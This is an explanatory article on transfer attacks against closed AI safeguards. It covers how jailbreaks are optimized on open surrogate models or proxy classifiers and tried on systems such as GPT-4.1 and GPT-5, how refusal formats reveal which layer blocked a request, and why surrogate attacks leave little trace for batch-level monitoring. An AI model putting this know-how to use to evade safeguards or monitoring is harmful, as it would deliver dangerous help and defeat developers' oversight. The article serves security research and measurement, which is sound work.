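# Surrogate models and proxy classifiers in attacks on closed AI safeguards

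## Closed AI systems, their safeguards and what an outsider can see

Many of the most capable AI models are available only as a service. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the model runs on the developer's computers, so users never hold its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer places safeguards around the model that are meant to stop people from getting help with things like biological weapons or computer intrusion. A closed guarded system is a model that outsiders can reach only through a service, with safeguards whose workings the developer does not publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, found that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring.

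A jailbreak is an input written to get a harmful answer past those safeguards. Someone attacking a closed system cannot inspect its safeguards for weak points. They can instead develop a jailbreak on a surrogate, a model that they fully control and use in place of the target, and then try it on the target. Or they can test repeated attempts on the target itself and learn from its responses. If a jailbreak developed on a surrogate also works on the target, that raises doubt about how much protection the developer gets from keeping its safeguards hidden.

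### The safeguard pipeline

Developers first train their models to refuse harmful requests, using feedback from people or other AI models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, says these methods are not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse, and that classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models. A safety classifier is a separate model that decides whether to block a request or an answer. Input classifiers check requests before they reach the guarded model, and output classifiers check the model's answers. The guarded model and its classifiers make up the safeguard pipeline.

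McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, wrote the simplest version of such a pipeline down as a rule. The input classifier gives a request q a score f_in(q) between 0 and 1, and the output classifier gives a score f_out to the model's answer m(q). The user receives the answer only if

f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out,

where t_in and t_out are thresholds that the developer picks. Otherwise the user gets a refusal or an empty reply. A low threshold catches more harmful requests and also blocks more innocent ones. McKenzie and colleagues set theirs so that each pipeline refused 15% of a set of benign queries, a rate that they call impractical for most applications. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a system built for commercial use. The two figures are not like for like, since the benign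 set included queries that models often refuse by mistake. Still, they suggest how little room a commercial service has to be strict.

Commercial pipelines are also more complex than the rule above. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, in which an output classifier checks the answer while the model is still producing it. In the later system, classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more, which assess the answer in the context of the whole conversation.

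When a student asks how vaccines train the immune system, the input classifier gives the question a low score, the model writes an explanation, and the output classifier finds nothing above its threshold. The student receives the answer and probably never notices the checks. If someone plainly asks for help producing a nerve agent, the input classifier's score exceeds its threshold and the system blocks the request before the model responds. If they disguise the request well enough to pass, the model may still refuse. If the model complies, the output classifier can detect the chemistry in the answer and block it, however innocent the question looked.

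Account enforcement works across requests. According to *Safety checks*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk levels gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. OpenAI can also delay its answer to a suspicious user while it runs more checks, or block only that user. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published shortly before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, adds that accounts the company assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. An attacker who fails often may therefore end up testing a stricter system than other customers use, or lose the account.

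### What an attacker may learn

An attacker with a copy of a classifier's weights can compute its score for any text and how each small change to the text would alter that score. Researchers call this white-box access. Outsiders have it for classifiers whose weights are public, but not for those that guard a closed AI system.

Everything else is black-box access, meaning access to outputs only, and it varies in how much the outputs reveal. The most informative kind returns scores. An attacker whose first draft scores 0.93 and whose second scores 0.90 knows that the second is better, but not why.

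An outsider may also be able to see which component blocked a request. Anthropic discloses this openly. Its documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal, each in a different format. When a classifier intervenes, the reply carries a marker with a policy category and a short explanation. When a request fails input validation, the service returns an error code. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A business that builds on the service needs this information to understand why its product stopped working and decide whether to retry on another model, but an attacker can use it to identify which layer to work on. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals from every component look alike. They also recommend running every request through all the stages even after an early stage has flagged it, since an attacker could infer from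 a quick refusal that an early stage was responsible.

If a developer follows that advice completely, the attacker has verdict-only feedback, which means they learn only whether the system blocked the input. It is hard to see how a developer could reveal less, because a service that answers some requests and declines others shows its verdict to whoever sent the request. The last grade, no feedback at all, therefore applies when the attacker chooses to prepare the whole attack elsewhere and first contacts the target when using it.

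A verdict without a score gives an attacker little to guide a search. Automated attacks mostly work by making a change, checking whether it helped, and keeping it if it did. Suppose a system blocks anything that scores above 0.05, and a change lowers the hidden score from 0.99 to 0.60. The change is a large improvement, but the attacker cannot see it because the system blocks both versions. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), identifies this as the core difficulty of attacking such classifiers, since a strong one often flags every version. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and if the classifier blocks 999 attempts in 1,000, the average attempt yields about a hundredth of a bit. UK AISI found that random search failed entirely even against basic classifiers. Its own automated method succeeded against two deployed systems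 using only verdicts, so the lack of a score makes a search harder but not impossible.

### Two routes and their costs

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish direct attacks from transfer attacks by the system on which the attack is constructed. Let L be the system the attacker wants to break and L₀ the system on which they construct the attack. The attack is direct if L₀ is the same as L, and a transfer attack if L₀ is a different model, called the surrogate. A surrogate for the safety classifier alone is a proxy classifier. An attacker can use a ready-made proxy or train one to imitate the target. Training an imitation requires querying the target to collect its verdicts, even though the attack is then optimized on the proxy.

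The computing for both the direct attack and the transfer attack is cheap. McKenzie and colleagues tried each against a pipeline they had built themselves, and spent 507 hours of H100 processor time (around $1,000) on the direct attack and 15 hours (around $30) on the transfer attack. The transfer attack was cheaper partly because the surrogate's scores let the search finish in fewer steps. Neither figure includes the considerable cost of the configurations they tried along the way.

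The number of queries differs far more. By the same team's count, the finished transfer attack needed only 40 queries to the target for each harmful request. That count makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it would be for an outsider, because the team picked the best candidates by checking them against the target's separate components, which an outsider could not ordinarily do. UK AISI's direct attacks took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. They produced universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests, including requests not used to develop them. An attacker would pay once to develop such a jailbreak and could then reuse it until the developer noticed.

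The larger difference is probably whether the developer notices the attack during the search. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says the repeated flags would likely have led to a ban on standard accounts. It advises developers to use batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests or accounts instead of checking each request alone. A direct attack on this scale produces plenty of data for such monitoring, but a transfer attack with a ready-made surrogate produces very little, because the long search runs on the attacker's own machines and the developer can see only the final attempts.

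### Attack success rate

Researchers summarise how well an attack works with its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer, under a stated judging rule. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version like this. For n requests and at most K tries at each,

attack success rate = (1/n) × (number of requests with at least one try t ≤ K for which J = 1),

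where J is the judge, a person or a program that marks each answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the name misleads: the figure is a fraction of the attacker's goals and says nothing direct about what fraction of attempts succeed.

The number of tries can therefore change the reported success rate a lot. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published comparison where one method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the second had one. In their own test, they sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the open-weight model Llama 2 7B, 50 times each with the randomness of its answers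 turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier survey had reported 88% on the same model. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but it makes several elaborate methods look less impressive.

An attacker can also get more tries by varying the attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the gap in success rate between the best single version of an attack and all tested versions taken together. The gap ranged from 18 to 33 percentage points across two families of attack and three models.

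The choice of judge affects the measured success rate at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, and it scored 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. It scored 2.7% under a judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of the 50 final responses they read from one of the three models, 31 only translated the request back into English. Judges can't simply be labelled strict or lenient, because the judge that gave this attack 2.7% gave a second attack 37.3%, while a trained classifier gave that second attack zero.

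Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors distort comparisons between systems. If α is the true success rate, and the judge recognises real successes at rate TPR and wrongly passes failures at rate FPR, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems have the same true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each, one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. To avoid inflated figures, McKenzie and colleagues counted only answers with top marks for both specificity and convincingness, and had the judge compare each answer with the original request instead of the disguised one.

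Scores also depend on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from the earlier survey and found questions about using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A high score on such a set is weak evidence that an attack can obtain dangerous help. Harder requests can raise or lower the score. When McKenzie and colleagues moved from a general set to one about weapons, the success rate of their strongest standard attack fell to zero against the two best pipelines, while most of the weaker pipelines were especially vulnerable on the weapons set.

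A figure may also cover only part of the pipeline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers, and states that they measure one layer. In the tests with repeated attempts, the model gets credit only if it avoids unsafe help on every attempt. Miss rates for separate layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. In that case, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a stack of seven safeguards and found that four of them returned the unprotected model's response to nearly every adversarial prompt. Those four added almost no protection on those prompts, which the test revealed only because it also scored the model without safeguards.

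## Why an attack made on one model can work on another

A transfer attack works only if the surrogate and the target make mistakes on the same inputs. Researchers have seen this happen for more than a decade, even between models that different teams built from different data and that have no obvious reason to share mistakes. Most of the theory comes from work on image classifiers, where an attacker can change an input by tiny amounts and the mathematics is simpler.

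### Early work on image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) traces the study of transfer to Szegedy and colleagues (2013), who tested whether adversarial examples built on one classifier of handwritten digits also fooled others, including ones trained on entirely separate images. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues turned transfer into an attack on machine-learning services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. They queried a target for labels, trained a surrogate (which they called a substitute model) on those labels, and used the surrogate to attack the target.

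Liu and colleagues then tested whether a particular wrong answer also transfers between models. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Untargeted examples built on one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted examples produced the chosen label every time on the network used to build them, but at most 4% of the time on any other. Larger changes to the image did not help.

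Building the targeted examples on four networks at once raised the success rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%. The team also tried these images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. By their own judgement, 18% of these images got a label close to the chosen one, compared with 2% of images built on a single network.

A safety classifier has only two verdicts, so any wrong verdict on a harmful request is the one the attacker wants. The guarded model can reply in many ways, and the attacker needs a particular harmful answer, not just something other than a refusal. Attacks on image classifiers transfer more easily when any wrong label will do than when the attacker needs a specific one. This suggests that an attack should transfer more easily to a hidden safety classifier than to the model behind it, though results on photographs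 are weak evidence for that.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that, even for images, the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. A useful theory therefore has to explain why only some pairs of models share errors.

### Shared features of the data

One explanation is that the cause lies in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. If the correct label y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to point towards the right label. It is robust if it stays useful even when an adversary makes the worst possible change to every input, within some limit. A non-robust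 feature is useful on normal inputs, but a small change can make it useless or make it point towards the wrong label.

Training for accuracy alone rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the right label, whether or not a person would notice it. A photograph of a dog may contain faint pixel patterns that predict "dog" well but that no person would notice. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs will probably both learn those patterns, so an attacker who reverses them to fool one classifier is likely to fool the other as well.

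Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering each training image slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a different class, then relabelling the image with that class. To a person, the images look mislabelled. In the harshest version, they moved all the images in each class to the same other class, so everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. New classifiers trained on this data still got 43.7% of normal test images right on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset where guessing would give 10% and normal training gave 95.3%. They had learned to do this only from patterns that people can't see, which must therefore also be present in normal images.

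To connect this with transfer, the team trained five network designs on data of this kind. The designs that learned most from it were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. This is a correlation across five designs, and the paper says that adversarial examples may have other causes too. It cites Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not exploit such features and do not transfer.

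Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) narrow the claim further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features are useful in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, but of little use under several methods that don't use labels. They describe the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. If they are right, then for an attack to transfer, the surrogate needs to have learned in a similar way to the target, as well as from similar data. An outsider rarely knows how the developer of a hidden classifier trained it.

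### The linear case

The feature account explains why attacks transfer, but it gives no way to calculate how much of an attack carries over. This is easier to calculate for a simple classifier. Suppose the target represents each input as a list of numbers x, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, the score is w·x, and the target blocks the input if the score is positive. The surrogate works the same way but has weights v.

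The attacker may change the input by a step of length e. The step that lowers the surrogate's score fastest points directly against v, so it is −e·v/|v|, where |v| is the length of v. When the attacker applies the same step to the target, the target's score changes by

w·(−e·v/|v|) = −e × (w·v)/|v| = −e × |w| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and v. In a direct attack v equals w, the cosine is 1, and the score falls by e × |w|. To bring a score of s down to zero, a direct attack needs a step of length s/|w|, while a transfer attack needs s/(|w| × cos θ). The surrogate therefore makes the necessary step longer by a factor of 1/cos θ. If the cosine is zero, the attack has no effect on the target, and if it is negative, the attack makes things worse.

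Suppose a target has weights w = (1, 3). The first feature might measure how much a request is about a forbidden subject, and the second might measure some property that ordinary requests never have, so its value is zero for all of them. An ordinary input then has the form (a, 0), and its score on the target is a.

A surrogate with weights (1, 0) also gives every ordinary input the score a. Its agreement with the target, the share of inputs on which the two give the same verdict, is 100%. But an attack on the surrogate changes only the first feature, because the surrogate has no weight on the second. Starting from the input (2, 0), this attack needs a step of length 2 to reach a score of zero. A direct attack on the target would also change the second feature, which has three times as much weight there, and would need a step of only 2/√10, or about 0.63. The transfer attack's step is therefore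 about 3.2 times as long.

A surrogate with weights (1, −3) also agrees with the target on every ordinary input. A step of length 1 against it lowers the first feature by 0.32 and raises the second by 0.95. The surrogate's score for the input (2, 0) falls from 2 to about −1.2, so the attack appears to have worked. But the same step raises the target's score by about 2.5 (−0.32 + 3 × 0.95), to about 4.5, and a longer step would raise it further.

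Agreement on ordinary inputs therefore does not guarantee transfer. Ordinary inputs never vary in the second feature, so testing more of them cannot reveal its weight, which a direct attack exploits most. A single unusual input, (1, −1), would expose the difference, because the target scores it −2 and lets it through while both surrogates block it. Measured agreement is evidence of transfer only to the extent that the test inputs resemble what an attack would produce.

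A surrogate doesn't have to agree with the target for an attack to transfer, either. Suppose the two have the same weights, but the target blocks scores above 0 and the surrogate blocks only scores above 5. If all the ordinary inputs score between 0 and 5, the models disagree on every one of them. An attacker who keeps lowering the surrogate's score below 5 would still make progress on the target as fast as with a direct attack.

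Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two models that give the same output for every possible input. Any attack on the input then transfers perfectly, even if the models differ internally. The difficulty is that models that agree on all the tested inputs may still disagree on others.

### Aligned gradients and simple surrogates

Over a small enough step, a real classifier behaves almost as if it were linear. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses this to extend the calculation, replacing the fixed weights with the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error on a given input would change with each small change to that input. A step of length e along the surrogate's gradient increases the target's error by roughly e times the size of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between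 the two gradients.

The size of the target's gradient does not depend on the surrogate. A target that reacts strongly to small changes is vulnerable to every attacker, and training that keeps its gradients small makes it harder to attack, either directly or through a surrogate. The attacker's choice of surrogate does affect the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, and attacks transferred better when the two gradients were more closely aligned.

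Demontis and colleagues add that a simple surrogate often works better than a complex one. A complex model's error rises and falls irregularly as the input changes, and many of the peaks come from accidents of its training data. An attack optimized on such a model may end at a peak that the target does not have. A simpler model's error changes more smoothly and would look much the same if the model were retrained on a fresh sample, so an attack on it is more likely to exploit something both models share. The researchers tested their account on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiment, they trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on a separate 5,900, and they never queried the target while preparing the attack.

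The networks that Liu and colleagues studied fit this account less well. The gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other. The formula predicts almost no transfer when the cosines are near zero, yet most of their untargeted examples transferred. When they plotted the regions in which each network classified a sample image correctly, the borders lined up closely.

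The difference between the two is most likely explained by the length of the step. The formula holds for small steps, and Liu and colleagues report that their smallest changes transferred poorly. Over a longer step, the gradient changes direction, and transfer depends on whether the step leaves the region that both networks classify correctly. A low cosine at the starting point is therefore weak evidence that a hidden model is safe from a transfer attack.

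### What the linear case leaves out for text

An attacker can make a pixel one percent brighter, but can change a word only by replacing it with another. The change that would lower a surrogate's score fastest usually corresponds to no text, so the attacker has to use a string that approximates it. That string may work better or worse against the target than the exact change would have.

Text also has no agreed measure of how large a change is. For pictures, a small e means that a person still sees the same picture. In a sentence, adding the single word "not" reverses the meaning, but a paraphrase can preserve it even if every word changes. The limit that matters to an attacker is that the guarded model must still be able to work out what the disguised request asks for.

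This makes a poor surrogate a bigger handicap than the formula implies. In the linear case, any positive cosine is enough if the attacker moves far enough. With text, moving further tends to garble the request, so the attacker may get past the classifier but receive a useless answer.

The linear case also has just one score. A safeguard pipeline has several components, and a change that helps an attack against one can hurt it against another. An attacker would need a surrogate for each component, or one attack that happens to work against all of them.

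### Shared representations in language models

Recent research has looked for the cause of transfer in language models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers a model turns its input into before it produces an answer. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models in pairs, measuring how similarly the two models represented harmless prompts and how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair with very similar representations showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

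This correlation could have other causes, such as two models from the same company sharing a weakness in their safety training. But when the team made one model more similar to another, jailbreaks transferred better between them, which suggests that similarity itself contributes to transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that in four open models, attacks tended to transfer better when they shifted a model's internal state further away from a direction associated with refusal. An outsider can't measure similarity or this shift on a closed system, because both measurements require its internal numbers.

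Gupta and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. They show mathematically that two networks can compute exactly the same function with quite different internal numbers, for example when one network's numbers are a rotated version of the other's. If an attacker changes the first network's internal numbers directly and applies the same change inside the second, the share of the effect that carries over is again a cosine. For a random rotation in H dimensions, its average size is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions, a normal size for a language model, that is just over 1%, and the change is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

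Their experiments mostly support this. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the input image transferred well between them, while changes to the internal numbers hardly transferred at all, except occasionally in the first layer. Attacks on the internal numbers of language models also failed to transfer.

The two papers are compatible because they compare different things. The similarity measure that Angell and colleagues used depends on which prompts a model places close to one another, and rotating all the internal numbers doesn't change that. Two networks that differ only by a rotation would therefore count as identical. An attacker needs a surrogate that groups and separates inputs as the target does, but its internal coordinates need not match the target's. Users of a closed system can only submit inputs, so the failure of attacks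 on internal numbers gives its developer no protection.

### Agreement without transfer in practice

Attacks built on a surrogate do not always transfer well to a model that usually agrees with it. An outsider can roughly measure agreement by sending the same inputs to both models. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) built attacks on a surrogate made of decision trees and tried them on other classifiers that sort network traffic into normal activity and types of intrusion. On five datasets, a small neural network agreed with the surrogate on 81% to 88% of inputs, but the main attack changed only 1% to 22% of the neural network's correct verdicts. Language models that did the same job agreed with the surrogate on 25% to 68% of inputs, and the attack changed 29% to 69% of their correct verdicts, averaged by dataset.

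The results for the neural network are more convincing than those for the language models. Some of the language models scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. If a model that accurate agreed with the surrogate on at most 68% of inputs, the surrogate must have been wrong on nearly a third of them, which would be odd for this kind of classifier. The attacks also gave the language models fractional values for things that come in whole numbers, such as packet counts. On the one dataset where Li checked, rounding these values cut the success rate by 22% to 26% for larger changes. Because this is a single-author preprint about traffic data, it supports the point of the linear example but does not show how large the gap would be for safety classifiers.

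The broadest comparison of open and closed language models concerns explanations, not attacks. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta studied when an open model can be used to explain why a closed one gives its answers. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In their main test, each model answered a yes-or-no question about a passage, and the researchers recorded how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and recorded how much that preference changed.

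The researchers scored each pair of models by r², which is 1 if a straight line predicts one model's numbers exactly from the other's and 0 if a line doesn't help at all. Unlike agreement, r² compares degrees of confidence as well as verdicts. The median was 0.718 for the models' answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting a sentence, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the text, so the researchers conclude that matching predictions are not enough to show that an explanation of an open model also applies to a closed one.

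Measurements inside the open models show where the difference arose. As in the linear case, the effect of a deletion depends on how far it moves the model's internal state and on the angle between that movement and the direction that separates "yes" from "no". The size of the movement matched well between models, with a median r² of 0.843, but the angle did not, with a median of 0.201.

The gap between answers and explanations in the headline figures does not hold for every group of questions. Much of the match in answers arises because both models tend to favour "yes" when "yes" is correct. When the correct answer was "yes", the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for deletions, and when it was "no", they were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the deletions matched better than the answers. The high figure for answers therefore partly reflects both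 models' competence, which is a reason to distrust it as a measure of similarity. The study does not establish that explanations always transfer worse than answers.

Averages also hid large differences between prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time when one sentence strongly supported its own answer, and 47% of the time otherwise. The test deleted sentences without searching for the most damaging change. An attacker can concentrate on changes with large effects, where a surrogate may be a better guide than the medians indicate.

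Chlenski and colleagues could include GPT-4o because its interface provides the probabilities of the most likely next words. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not provide these probabilities. Outsiders cannot calculate even the simpler of the two measures for those systems and can compare only their answers.

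## Attacks developed on open-weight models and tried on closed ones

An attacker can build an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one, even without a way to measure how similar the two models are. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and researchers still use their method as a baseline.

### The 2023 attack

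Zou and colleagues added a string of text, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looked for the suffix that made a surrogate most likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. A model that begins this way often goes on to comply, because it generates each word based on the words before it. GCG requires white-box access to the surrogate because it uses the surrogate's gradients to choose which changes to the suffix to test. The attacker doesn't need access to the target until the suffix is finished.

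The surrogates were Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models from 2023. The team optimized each suffix on many requests and several surrogates at once, so that it would depend less on any one model's quirks. They then tried the suffixes on closed models. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to about 87% of the test requests, Google's PaLM 2 to 66%, GPT-4 to 47% and Claude 2 to 2%.

Those figures count a request as a success if any one of several suffixes worked. With a single suffix, the rates were about 47% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Vicuna was fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested this might be why the attack did so well on OpenAI's models. If so, the GPT-3.5 result reflects an attack using a surrogate that partly imitates the target, and a closed model with no such imitator could be harder to attack.

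In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested how well such suffixes transferred between 13 open models and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent. Much depended on how the developer had trained the target to refuse. Models trained only to imitate example answers, like Vicuna, were easy to attack, while those also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were very hard to attack, even with suffixes optimized on the target itself. Because the study covered only open models, it does not refute the 2023 figures for closed ones, but it suggests that those figures depended heavily on which models Zou and colleagues happened to pair.

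Two papers give later figures for the same attack on closed models. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) lists 53.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 19.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 12.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists 31.33% for GPT-4.1 and 0% for GPT-5.

The attack has clearly weakened since 2023, although it did better on GPT-4.1 than on the older GPT-4 Turbo. Some of that difference is not due to the attack. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 16.33% of the requests when Lian and colleagues asked without the suffixes, so the suffixes added only 15 percentage points. The two papers' figures probably also come from different selections of requests, so they are only roughly comparable.

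### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues had more success attacking image classifiers when they built an attack on several surrogates at once. This approach is awkward with language models that have different tokenizers. A tokenizer is a program that splits text into the short pieces (tokens) that a model reads, and GCG's gradients refer to the tokens of one tokenizer.

Nurlanov and colleagues avoid this with RAILS, which tests random changes to a suffix and needs only the surrogates' output probabilities, not their gradients. Like GCG, it looks for text that makes the surrogates likely to begin by agreeing. Such an opening doesn't reliably predict success. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 began its answer with "Sure" and then refused, while three closed models answered the same prompt. RAILS therefore also checks which suffixes drew harmful answers from the surrogates, and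 tries up to 20 of those on the target for each request.

The closed targets were Gemini 1.5 Pro and the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. All three were old when the paper appeared in January 2026, five months after GPT-5 was released. The table gives the attack success rate for some of the surrogate combinations the team tried.

| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
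|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 and Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Adding surrogates helped against GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini, but not reliably against GPT-4 Turbo, where using Llama 2 alone worked slightly better than combining it with Vicuna and Qwen.

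Nurlanov and colleagues say that adding a model with a different tokenizer raised the rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%, and conclude that mixing tokenizers is the main cause of transfer. Their table does not support this well. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 rather than adding a model, and the same replacement lowered the rates on the other two targets.

Another reason to doubt the tokenizer explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo share a tokenizer. Llama 3's vocabulary contains all of that tokenizer's tokens, while Llama 2's contains only 14% of them. If a closer match made the attack transfer better, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 should have helped against both OpenAI models, but it helped against only one and lowered its results by 22 percentage points against the other. Llama 3 also differs from Llama 2 in its training data and safety training, either of which could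 matter more.

Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of requests out of 41, so the team probably tested 41. If so, the attack's successes on GPT-4 Turbo rose from five to nine, which could easily be due to chance. The fall on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 34 to 25, is harder to explain that way.

The paper's headline comparison also uses the best combination for each target, which gives 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%. An attacker who had never tested GPT-4 Turbo would not know to switch to Llama 3 for it. The combination that did best on the other two targets scored 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, below the 19.5% the paper lists for the 2023 attack.

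The attack was allowed 20 attempts per request. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, its 22% success rate corresponds to about 1.2% per attempt. This is a rough estimate because real requests vary in difficulty, but an attacker would probably fail many times for each success and might lose their account. Nurlanov and colleagues did not test the attack against separate input or output filters.

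When the team optimized RAILS directly on the open models, it succeeded on 90.2% of requests to Llama 2 and on every request to Vicuna and Qwen. Suffixes with more room to adapt to Llama 2 worked better on that model but worse on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini. Demontis and colleagues found something similar with complex surrogates. An attack's success on the surrogate therefore isn't enough to judge how well it will transfer.

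### A partial success on GPT-5

Lian and colleagues argue that earlier attacks transfer poorly because they aim for one exact phrase at the start of the model's answer. Such a search tends to end in nonsense text that happens to suit the surrogate. Their semantic representation attack counts any answer with the harmful meaning as a success and searches only among suffixes that read as plausible language. An improved version runs the search on Vicuna 7B, a small model from the family Zou and colleagues used in 2023.

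Changing the surrogate made a large difference for some open targets. The basic version obtained harmful answers from Llama 2 7B on 30.33% of requests, and the improved version on all of them. The researchers' explanation is that Llama 2 concentrates its probability on a few possible replies, mostly refusals, which leaves little to guide a search. Vicuna spreads its probability more widely, so a search on Vicuna can find suffixes that a search on Llama 2 would miss. If so, a good surrogate may need to be both similar to the target and easier to search.

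On GPT-4.1, the improved version succeeded on 46.67% of requests. Two older methods, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded on 41.00% and 43.33%. A set of jailbreaks written by people succeeded on 4.33%, which was lower than the rate for the plain requests, so adding attack text can make a closed system more likely to refuse.

Success rates on GPT-5 were much lower. Plain requests and all the earlier methods the team tried scored zero. The basic version of the team's attack scored 1.67%, and the improved version scored 18.67%. These percentages fit a test set of 300 requests, which would mean the improved version succeeded 56 times.

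GPT-5 was therefore much harder to attack than GPT-4.1, but an attack developed on Vicuna 7B, a far less capable model from 2023, still worked on it for nearly a fifth of the requests. This is evidence against the expectation that closed models will become safe from transfer simply by moving further ahead of open ones.

Lian and colleagues chose the attack setting behind this figure by trying four on GPT-5 itself and reporting the best one. This probably inflated the figure only slightly, because two of the other settings scored 16.00% and 16.67%. The fourth scored 1.67%, however, so an attacker who chose a setting without testing it on GPT-5 could have had almost no success.

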